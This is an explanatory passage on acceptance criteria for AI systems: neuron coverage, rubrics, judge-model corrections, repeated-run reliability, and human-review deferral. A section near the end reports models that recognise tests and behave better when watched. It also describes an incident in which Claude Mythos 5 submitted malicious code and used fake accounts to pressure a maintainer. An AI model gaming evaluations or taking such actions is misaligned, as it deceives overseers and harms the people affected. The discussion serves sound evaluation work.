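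What Ma and colleagues' comparison lacked was a group of new inputs that cause no errors. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, added one in a study of language models. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspelling a word. Some changes left the model's answer correct and others made it wrong. The table gives the coverage that each kind of change added, in percentage points:

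| Type of model | Boundary coverage: answer still correct | Boundary coverage: answer now wrong | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75): answer still correct | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75): answer now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like BERT | 19.3 | 19.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Like Llama-2 | 21.6 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Like T5 | 20.8 | 19.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Texts that caused errors added only about 0.3 points more coverage than harmless ones, averaged over all the measures in the study. Many of the differences are statistically significant, but they are too small to identify a test set that reveals errors. Using coverage to guide test generation produced less than 5% more adversarial examples.

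Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets containing many slight variations of a small sample of those texts. For classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order, with the original texts highest, in 26 of 33 settings. In 30 of 33, it correctly ranked sets by how well they represented different classes.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to this kind of experiment because it assumes the expected order. Inputs that look like duplicates to a person may produce very different activity in a network. This is a good reason not to treat the 26 of 33 as an accuracy rate. But the result is encouraging for a tester who wants to know whether a test set contains near-duplicates, because that tester probably cares about variety as people see it.

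### Neural Coverage and surprise adequacy

Kim and colleagues mainly target Neural Coverage, a measure introduced in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). Its supporters argue that dividing neurons' outputs into "on" and "off", or into sections, hides differences in how a network behaves. Neural Coverage instead measures how widely those outputs vary and how they vary together.

The score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 10 and −10 gives a final score of 100, while starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order of the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure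 also has no maximum, so a buyer could not set a target such as 90%.

Surprise adequacy compares the neuron outputs from a test input with those from the training data. In the simplest version, the input's surprise is the distance between its outputs and those of the nearest training example. If the nearest training image of a person gave outputs of 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and a test image gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the surprise is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Other versions measure distance differently or estimate how likely the outputs are.

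Testers measure surprise coverage by dividing the range of surprise values into equal buckets and counting the buckets that the tests fill. With ten buckets between 0 and 2, the image above falls in the third. A test set that fills seven of the ten has 70% coverage. The testers have to choose the upper limit, and they could fill the highest buckets with unrealistic images.

A railway could use surprise to decide which unlabelled recordings reviewers should look at first, but it should not rely on surprise to find people the system misses. If a person in dark clothes produces almost the same neuron outputs as an empty track, the image will have a low surprise score and the system will probably miss the person. Neither Harel-Canada and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested surprise coverage, so their negative results do not directly apply to it.

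### Why a neuron is not like a line of code

Programmers write a branch to handle a particular case, so a branch that no test has run points to an untested case. Neurons seldom have such a clear meaning. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite visualisation research in which a single neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. A test that activates that neuron with a cat shows nothing about how the network handles cars. A neuron also isn't a requirement, since nobody asked for it or decided what it should do.

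Neurons are also easy to activate. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. In Ren and colleagues' study, the 5,000 original texts activated every neuron in BERT at a threshold of 0.25, so further tests could not raise coverage at that threshold.

Faults often depend on combinations of active neurons, which neuron coverage ignores. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car because of the red nose. A tester could activate the "nose" neuron with an ordinary face and the "red" neuron with a red car, and reach full coverage without showing the network a clown. One image can also activate several neurons that should be tested separately. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, a picture with both a vehicle and a stop sign activates the neurons for both, so the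 test set can reach coverage without including a stop sign on an empty road.

Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that code coverage was not strongly correlated with how effective tests were. Code coverage does, however, reliably identify code that no test has run. Neuron coverage can't reliably identify the untested parts of a network, because a neuron below the activation threshold can still influence the output, and some neurons may stay below the threshold for every realistic input.

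### Whether any coverage measure is meaningful

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI systems have no meaningful coverage criteria. Tests can exercise a network's neurons without covering the situations that matter for safety, and with current measures, running more tests or more varied ones does not increase confidence correspondingly. Sifakis adds that success in a hard situation does not guarantee success in an easier one, so a camera that detects a crouching person on a rainy night still needs tests with upright people in daylight.

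Sifakis's conclusion seems right for neurons, but it is too broad for conditions of use. After 299 independent encounters in a cell without a miss, the railway can state its confidence in recall for that cell, provided that the encounters represent those in service, but it cannot calculate how many important conditions are missing from its list.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also consider neuron coverage weak evidence of safety, but propose a replacement. Testers would describe each scene in terms of objects and events, then record which entities, relations and changes of state the tests include. The tests would also cover known failure modes and situations close to the limits of safe operation. On the railway, coverage items might include a person behind a signal post, a person stepping from a footpath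 onto the track, and an alarm that stops when the person crouches.

This would improve on the 24 cells by including relations and sequences of events, and a buyer could understand each item. But somebody still has to decide what to list. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and uncertain perception carry over into the description of the scene. If the railway built its coverage record from the camera's own output, a person the camera failed to detect would be missing from the record too. Staged encounters would avoid this. The proposal is a research agenda, and experiments are still needed to test whether this kind of coverage finds more faults.

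Researchers who still see value in internal coverage now make a more modest case for it than in 2018. Ren and colleagues recommend it as a complement to other methods, chiefly for judging how varied the tests are. Internal coverage can also direct attention to unusual inputs. Ma and colleagues found that existing test data seldom pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, which a list of weather conditions could not have shown.

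### What "90% neuron coverage" would show

If a supplier reports 90% neuron coverage, 90% of the neurons exceeded the activation threshold for at least one test input. The figure does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. A camera system that missed every person in the test could have the same coverage as one that found them all.

The difficulty of reaching 90% depends mainly on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of their original sets of 100 images before altering them:

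| Activation threshold | Average coverage across the eight networks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% |

At a threshold of 0, four of the eight networks had coverage above 90% with 100 ordinary images. At 0.75, none was above 5%, and even the images altered to increase coverage raised none above about 12%. The choice of measure affects coverage as much as the threshold does. In Ren and colleagues' study, BERT's coverage on the same 5,000 texts ranged from 2.7% to 100%, depending on the measure and its settings.

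A contract that required 90% neuron coverage would therefore have to specify the measure, the threshold and which parts of the network count as neurons. Even then, the supplier could reach 90% with images that contain no snow and nobody lying down. The railway would do better to leave neuron coverage out of its acceptance criteria and put the effort into encounters in the dangerous cells.

The supplier can still use these measures during development. If 10,000 simulated snow scenes reach hardly any more sections than the first 100 did, the simulator is probably producing near-copies. Higher coverage does not show that the scenes differ in meaningful ways, since Ren and colleagues showed that harmless noise also raises it. The supplier can also have people examine recordings that push neurons outside the range seen in training. This work requires access to the network's internal values, so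 a buyer usually cannot do it alone.

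## Criteria and coverage for language models and agents

The railway's camera system answers one question about each scene, so testers can count its errors. A language model receives free text, and many answers to the same request may be acceptable. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions. It can also reach the right result through bad actions, or do harm before it finishes. A criterion still needs the same seven parts, but the measure, the unit and the coverage are harder to write.

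A hypothetical online shop wants an assistant to "handle complaints helpfully". The assistant can look up orders, pay refunds of up to €100, arrange replacements and transfer customers to staff.

### From "helpful" to a rubric

A rubric is a list of items that a grader checks in each output, with a rule for combining them. The shop can write one in four steps:

1. Staff read about 50 real conversations, mark each one good or bad, and note why.
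2. They turn the reasons into yes-or-no items that cover one thing each. "Polite and accurate" needs two items.
3. They mark the items that a conversation must never fail.
4. Two people grade new conversations separately, and the team rewrites any item on which they often disagree.

The shop should finish all this before the acceptance test, because of criteria drift.

Suppose a customer writes that headphones bought 34 days ago have stopped working. The shop takes back unwanted goods for 30 days, but it repairs or replaces faulty ones for two years. An assistant that pays a refund would please the customer and break the policy. One that cites the 30-day limit would be wrong too. The rubric might look like this:

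| Item | Kind | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision matches the policy (here, repair or replacement) | Essential | A grader with an answer that staff wrote beforehand |
| The assistant promises nothing that the policy does not offer | Essential | A grader with the policy |
| The order record shows the right action on the right order | Essential | A program |
| The customer learns what happens next, and when | Desirable | A grader |
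| The assistant does not ask for information the customer has already given | Desirable | A grader |

A conversation passes if it meets all three essential items and at least one desirable one. Averaging the items would be a poor rule, because an assistant that sent the replacement to the wrong customer but did everything else right would score 80%. The third item relies on the order record because a model can write "I've arranged your replacement" without arranging anything.

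"Has a warm tone" would be a weak item because graders will disagree about it. "Does not blame the customer for the fault" covers less, but graders can agree on it more easily.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group, has applied an all-or-nothing standard to its own work. It gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results on the criteria it would use for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats 100% as the score at which Epoch could hand a task over to a model.

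Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used 11 tasks and six models. The two best models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Someone who saw only the score could not tell whether the models lost the remaining 35% because of formatting or because of errors like this one.

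In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An employer choosing between them on that index would have missed the 17-point gap. The index also did not show that, in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

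The standard depends on which person the employer has in mind. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee. The result "none on any task" also partly reflects which tasks were chosen. Epoch had already dropped a simple charting task because a model usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The tasks are few and come from one employer, so the shop would learn more from grading 50 of its own conversations than from Epoch's averages.

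### Behaviour documents as specifications

AI developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, generally placing a developer's above a user's, and illustrates many rules with better and worse replies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining values and the reasons for them, but also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Testers can derive acceptance criteria from these documents, but neither document is itself a criterion because neither sets a pass mark or an amount of testing.

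They first split the document into single statements. For each statement, they write requests to which it clearly applies, requests near its limits, and requests to which it doesn't apply, then grade the model's replies against it. The last group catches a model that refuses everything.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues automated much of this in *SpecEval* (2025). They took more than 100 statements from developers' documents, used language models to write the requests and grade the replies, and tested 16 models from six developers. As a minimum standard, they expected each developer's model to satisfy the developer's own document when graded by the developer's own model. Even by this standard, they found inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers.

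Testing one statement at a time cannot reveal that two statements conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such conflicts by generating situations in which a model has to favour one legitimate principle over another. They compared the replies of 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that the replies diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong divergence tended to point to a problem in the specifications, such as principles that contradict each other or wording that allows several readings.

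The shop's own instructions may have the same fault. "Follow the returns policy" and "never leave a customer without a solution" conflict when somebody wants to return unwanted shoes after 40 days. No model can obey both, so counting the reply as a failure would blame the supplier for the shop's mistake. Ten instructions make only 45 pairs, so staff can check them by hand and record which instruction takes priority. Running several models on the same requests is an easy way to find further conflicts, but it will miss any instruction that all the models misread the same way.

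### Judge models and their errors

Staff cannot read every conversation in a test of 10,000, so many teams use a judge model to grade them. The judge receives the conversation, the rubric and any reference answer. It passes some bad answers and flags some good ones.

Suppose a judge flags 4% of the answers. By comparison with human grades, it catches 90% of bad answers and passes 98% of good ones, so it wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The true rate of bad answers follows from these three figures:

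true rate = (share flagged − share of good answers flagged) / (share of bad answers flagged − share of good answers flagged)

= (4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 2.3%

Counting confirms this. Of 10,000 answers, 227 are bad, and the judge flags about 204 of them. It also flags about 196 of the 9,773 good answers, so it flags 400 in total, or 4%, and nearly half of those are good. If the shop's limit was 3% bad answers, the system would appear to fail at the raw rate of 4% but pass at the corrected rate of 2.27%.

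The corrected figure is uncertain, though, because people have measured the judge's error rates on a limited sample. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 bad answers that people have graded, the margin depends mostly on how many good answers they have graded:

| Good answers graded by people | 95% margin around 2.3% |
|---|---|
| 200 | ± 2.2 points |
| 500 | ± 1.4 points |
| 1,200 | ± 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | ± 0.6 points |

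Good answers matter more because they are so common that a small change in the share wrongly flagged affects the result a lot. The 100 bad answers are harder to find. They can't come from the answers the judge flagged, because by definition it caught all of those. If the true rate of bad answers is 2.3%, people would have to grade about 4,400 random answers to find 100 bad ones.

This correction is worth the effort mainly when the shop can reuse the judge's error rates across many tests. For a single test, having people grade 1,200 random answers without the judge would give a margin of about 0.8 points, slightly better than the third row.

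A more efficient design has people grade separate samples of the answers the judge flagged and the answers it passed. Suppose they grade 200 of the 400 flagged answers and find 102 bad, then grade 1,000 of the 9,600 passed answers and find two bad. The estimate is 400 × 102/200 + 9,600 × 2/1,000 = 223 bad answers in 10,000, or 2.2%. The upper 95% bound is about 2.7%, which is below the 3% limit, so the assistant passes with 1,200 human grades. With the error-rate correction, 1,300 grades would give a bound of 3.1% and the assistant would fail.

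Error rates measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. If the same judge flagged only 1.5% of a new set, the formula would give a negative rate of bad answers. That can happen by chance, but the judge may also be treating the new answers differently. The shop should also avoid letting a model grade its own work, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

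Human grades are also an unreliable reference. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams conducted by language models, summarises research on human graders. In one study, 28 people graded computing coursework with a shared rubric. They showed almost no agreement with each other and were inconsistent when they regraded their own cases. In British clinical examinations for doctors, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. An error of that size would obscure a true rate of 2.3%, so the shop should have two people grade each case in the human sample and a third settle disagreements.

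### Success every time

A customer who asks the same question on two days should get the right answer on both. If each run independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. For a 95% chance of eight successes, each run would need a 99.4% success rate.

An average success rate does not show how many tasks an assistant completes on every run. Suppose two assistants each succeed in 95% of runs, and each task is run eight times. If the first has a 5% chance of failing on each run of every task, it will complete all eight runs on about 66% of tasks. If the second always fails on one task in 20 and never fails on the rest, it will complete all eight on 95% of tasks.

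Testers can estimate repeated success from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the chance that k runs drawn at random from those n were all successful is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a model answers correctly in five of six runs, its estimated chance of success is 83% for a single run, but its chance of succeeding in all of four runs is only 5 / 15 = 33%.

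Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this measure on 18 models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. A model gets full credit for a group only if it would answer all four questions correctly four times each, 16 answers in all:

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 16 | Correct all 16 times |
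|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. That average would have been about 60% if their failures had been spread evenly and independently, but the failures clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating a test reveals these intermittent failures, but more varied tests are needed to find the consistent ones.

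Tests must include varied wordings, because a correct answer to one wording of a refund request is weak evidence that the model will answer another correctly. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures.

These percentages do not predict how well an assistant will perform in use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the results less relevant to a text-only assistant. They did not ask people to repeat the questions, and people answered only 90.8% of the original ones correctly on one try, so a buyer cannot assume that human staff would get all 16 right. A judge model graded the answers, and the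 audit of its grading covered only the answers it had marked wrong. Refusals counted as errors, and excluding them would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%, so a criterion has to state how it treats refusals.

The shop could require that the assistant succeed in all eight runs on at least 95% of tasks, with 95% confidence. Under the zero-failure rule, the assistant would then have to complete 59 tasks, eight times each, without a failure in any of the 472 runs. The eight runs of a task count as one case, much like the frames of one railway encounter.

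The success rates of an agent's steps multiply in the same way. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes all 20 without a mistake in 82% of attempts. But agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the shop should measure how often the finished task is right instead of calculating it from the steps. It should separately record any mistake that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a stranger.

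### Coverage by task, user, language, tool and risk

Nobody can list the ways in which a customer might describe broken headphones, but the shop can list what customers want and what the assistant can do. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from six kinds of risk and assigns tests to each. The third column applies them to the shop:

| Risk | Tests in the framework | Example for the shop |
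|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with expert answers; checks that the answer matches the documents retrieved | Return periods for each type of product |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the system should refuse or redirect | A customer asks whether a burn from a faulty charger needs a doctor |
| Privacy and security | Invented personal details placed in the data, to see whether they leak | One customer asks about another's order |
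| Bias | The same request with different personal details | The same complaint under different names |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of tests, repeated after each change | A new version of the model |
| Deliberate misuse | Attacks by a red team, kept afterwards as repeatable tests | Attempts to obtain refunds on false grounds |

Zhou also assigns each risk to a layer of the system: the filters that block forbidden inputs and outputs, the part that retrieves documents and writes the model's instructions, or the surrounding application. This helps a team see where to fix a failure. If the assistant quotes an old returns policy, for instance, retrieval may have supplied the wrong document.

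The framework comes from a literature review and experience with one product, an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. No experiment compares it with another way of choosing tests. It doesn't include thresholds or decision rules, so each organisation has to set its own.

Five tasks (refunds, replacements, late deliveries, account changes and questions outside the assistant's role) and three languages give the shop 15 cells. It might require 93 refund conversations in each language with at most one failure, which supports a 95% success rate with 95% confidence. In each of the other 12 cells, 20 conversations would reveal a serious weakness, bringing the total to 519. The conversations should come from real customer messages, because staff who invent them tend to write clearly and mention the order number.

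Tools need their own coverage, because an assistant that works correctly when the order system is running may tell customers that their orders do not exist when the system is down. For each of the assistant's four tools, the shop can test a normal response, an empty one, an error message and an outdated record, which makes 16 coverage items.

To compare user groups, the shop could send 100 complaints twice, once in fluent English and once with a learner's mistakes. Some decisions will differ because the model's output varies from run to run, so the shop should also send the fluent version twice and check whether the learner's version changes more decisions than repetition does. For deliberate misuse, the failure rate the shop can tolerate determines how many attacks to try, as with any red-team test.

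### Accepting part of the work

A system that fails its criterion may still handle part of the work well. The buyer can accept that part and send the rest to people if there is a way to identify the difficult cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method for this on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

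The method has three steps:

1. On half of the cases, find the confidence level above which the buyer can accept verdicts unseen. Choose the one that sends the fewest cases to people while the whole process reaches its target plus a margin of five percentage points.
2. Freeze that level.
3. On the other half, calculate a lower 95% confidence bound for the whole process. It qualifies if the bound reaches the target.

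The reliability of the whole process is:

share accepted × success among accepted cases + share reviewed × success of the review

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, this was 70.4% × 83.7% + 29.6% × 90% = 85.6%. The lower bound was 82.6%, above the target of 76%.

Sixteen systems took the test, and these four show how differently it can turn out:

| System | Correct when working alone | Cases sent to people | Lower bound | Verdict at 76% |
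|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | Qualifies |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | Qualifies |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | Does not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Qualifies only because people review everything |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well stated confidence predicted mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, too few to separate good verdicts from bad. Over a range of targets, 95% of the choices qualified when the first step included the margin, compared with 46% when it did not.

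The 90% success rate for human review is assumed rather than measured, so Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest rate at which each system would still qualify. That rate is 68% for Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5.6-Luna it is 89%, only one point below the assumed rate. Reviewers may well succeed less often than they would on ordinary cases, because the cases that reach them are the difficult ones.

A single target for the whole process can also hide poor work in the part that nobody checks. About one in six of the verdicts that Sonnet 5's process accepted unchecked was wrong. A buyer should set a separate error limit for that part.

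*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets that kind of limit. The agent is a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. In most of the tests, it takes a history, orders examinations and submits a diagnosis. The same model then reviews the evidence without seeing its diagnosis or reasoning, and rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. The researchers combine the probabilities it assigns to the five levels into one score.

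The plan accepts the half of cases with the highest scores. It requires a lower 95% bound of at least 95% correct among them, and it tries the cheapest option first. If one run per patient fails the requirement, the agent works through each case five times and the plan uses the diagnosis on which the runs agree. If that fails too, clinicians see every patient. The researchers repeated the procedure on 200 random divisions of each group, with one part of the cases for choosing the option and the other for checking it:

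| Patients | Correct overall | Correct in the accepted half, one run | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with seven common acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% | One run was enough in 98% of divisions |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | Five runs in 82% of divisions |
| 274 from nine groups of specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | Clinicians saw everyone, even with the limit lowered to 90% |
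| 181 with liver cancer | 92.3% | 98.9% | Clinicians saw everyone in 72% of divisions |

Running the agent five times helped with abdominal pain because many of its mistakes there did not recur in every run. For example, it correctly diagnosed one patient's inflamed gallbladder in four of the five runs. Repetition could not help where the agent lacked the necessary skill or evidence. In the mixed specialties, it misdiagnosed 31 patients in all five runs.

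The liver group shows the effect of a small sample. The researchers chose the option using 120 cases, about 60 of them in the accepted half. With 60 cases, a single mistake brings the lower bound below 95%, so even a good overall result usually failed. Rejecting it was probably wise anyway, because every accepted patient had the same, more common type of cancer, and a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports was as accurate over the whole group. When the researchers removed the imaging, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 84.6%.

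The agent's own model also judged each diagnosis against the reference. Its judgments matched those of a larger model on 99.5% of the common acute cases but only 96% of a sample of the abdominal cases. That 4% disagreement is large compared with the 1.7 points by which the accepted half exceeds its limit.

Both studies place the human check after the agent has finished, which works for a verdict or diagnosis that nobody has acted on. The shop's assistant may already have paid the refund by then, so its check has to come before the payment. That interruption can change what the assistant and the customer do next. Chatrath and colleagues point out that testers must then run or simulate the whole process with the check in place, because saved conversations no longer show what would have happened.

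### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the system behaves in service as it did in the test. Unlike a camera, a language model may detect signs of a test in the text it receives, such as an implausible name or an unusually tidy task, and behave differently.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does something forbidden in 5% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 1%, but the rate in service, where there are no tests to recognise, is 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around 1%.

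An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the situation, newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Counting attacks cannot settle the disagreement, because either cause would reduce them.

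Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the reassurance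 will weaken as models become more capable, even if the test results stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although METR states that there were no redactions and none of its conclusions changed.

A buyer can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and comparing the failure rate in those tests with the rate in live conversations that staff check. A clear difference would be a warning, though small samples will miss rare misconduct. For the worst outcomes, the shop should rely on limits outside the model. If the payment software blocks any refund above €100 without staff approval, that limit holds whether or not the model recognises a test.

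## Deciding acceptance and repeating the decision after changes

When the tests end, the railway has to turn separate results for missed people, needless stops, performance with a dirty lens, differences between groups and the driver's override into one decision. The rule for doing this belongs in the test plan, along with the criteria.

### Which criteria must pass and which can be traded

The system must pass a criterion regardless of its other results if good results elsewhere would not make up for the harm of failing it. For example, better detection by day does not protect a track worker whom the camera misses at night. Start-up time and maintenance can be traded against each other because the railway bears the burden of both, and it might accept a slower start from a camera that needs less cleaning.

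*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) builds this distinction into a rule for agents that modify themselves. An update must improve at least one main measure by a useful amount without worsening any protected ability by more than a set margin. Whatever its scores, it must also pass every mandatory check, such as a limit on the tools the agent may use.

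An average would allow such offsets. Suppose the camera finds 99.8% of people in most conditions but only 60% of those lying or crouching in snow at night, who make up 1% of encounters. Its overall recall is 99.4%, so it meets the 99% threshold while missing two in five of these people. Rarer disasters can affect an average even less. If the online shop's assistant sends money to a stranger in one conversation out of 10,000, its average score falls by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for such events.

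If the parties do allow trading between measures, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) advises them to declare the formula for combining the measures in advance and to justify which threshold takes priority if two conflict. Each traded measure also needs a minimum acceptable level. Otherwise, a very cheap camera could pass even if it took an hour to start.

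### What happens when every criterion must pass

Requiring every criterion to pass can often reject a good system. If a good system has an independent 0.95 probability of passing each of the 24 cells, it passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29%. To pass overall 80% of the time, it would need a 99.1% chance in each cell. If results in different cells tend to rise and fall together, the overall chance is higher than 29%, but at most 95%. The railway can improve a good system's chances by testing more in each cell or by demanding less of the cells where failure is less dangerous, as the plan with 208 encounters in some cells and 20 in others did.

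Requiring a system to pass all 24 tests does not by itself raise the risk of false acceptance. Suppose the system misses slightly too many people in one cell, and the test for that cell passes such a system 5% of the time. Its overall chance of acceptance is at most 5%, because it must also pass the other 23 tests. Statisticians often correct for multiple tests by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but here that would only make good systems less likely to pass. In the strictest plan, it would raise the requirement in every cell from 299 encounters without a miss to 615.

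A correction is necessary when passing one of several tests is enough for acceptance. If a supplier submits ten versions that each miss slightly more than 1% of people, and each gets a new 299-encounter test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The same problem arises if the railway tests ten suppliers' systems and buys any that passes, or if a system needs to pass on only one of several measures.

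If the contract allows at most ten attempts, the railway can give each a 0.5% risk instead of 5%. When nobody knows how many attempts there will be, it can use Lonkar's schedule, which gives attempt number j this share of the total risk:

share = 6 / (π² × j²)

The shares add up to 1, no matter how many attempts there are. With a total risk of 5%, the first version gets about 3% and needs 348 encounters without a miss. The second needs 486 and the tenth 806. The count of attempts does not restart after a rejection, so suppliers have a reason to submit a version only when they expect it to pass.

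### Pass, fail and inconclusive

The three verdicts that Bellibatlu and colleagues use in RISED work for the camera as well. Take the test of 628 encounters, with a limit of 1% on missed people:

| Misses in 628 encounters | Verdict | What the result supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Pass | The true miss rate is below 1% |
| 3 to 11 | Inconclusive | Neither claim |
| 12 or more | Fail | The true miss rate is above 1% |

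The system enters service only if it passes. The other two verdicts both leave the old system in place, but Lonkar advises recording them separately because they call for different responses.

After an inconclusive result, Lonkar allows more testing only if the plan provided for it or the statistical method accounts for repeated looks at the data. More testing may also be impractical. With five misses, the measured miss rate is 0.8%. If that is the true rate, the railway would need about 14,000 encounters for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1%.

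The railway's second option is to narrow the operating domain. If the misses occurred in snow, it can switch the system off when it snows and rely on the driver. But choosing the domain after the test brings back the problem of multiple attempts. Suppose the system is slightly too weak in ten of the 24 cells. If the railway drops the cells that fail and keeps the rest, there is a 40% chance that at least one weak cell stays in the domain. Testing the remaining cells again on new encounters would reduce that chance to about 2.5%.

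The railway can also add a safeguard, such as a lower speed limit. Halving a train's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter, so at 40 km/h the camera would need to detect a person at 100 metres instead of 400. But the slower train is a different system and needs its own test in those conditions. After a clear failure, the railway has the same options, except that more testing of the same version would be pointless. If neither a narrower domain nor a safeguard is acceptable, the railway has to reject the system.

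Without a statement of uncertainty, nobody can tell a pass from an inconclusive result. In an illustration by Lee and colleagues, an organisation sets a risk limit of 0.25, and its system is acceptable for deployment because it scores 0.18. The example leaves out what the score measures, how many tests produced it and how far it might be from the true value. If 0.18 were the share of bad results in 50 tests, the upper 95% bound would be about 0.29, above the limit, and the result would be inconclusive. With 200 tests, the bound would be about 0.23 and the system would pass. Lee and colleagues' own template for such arguments calls for a confidence interval, which their illustration lacks.

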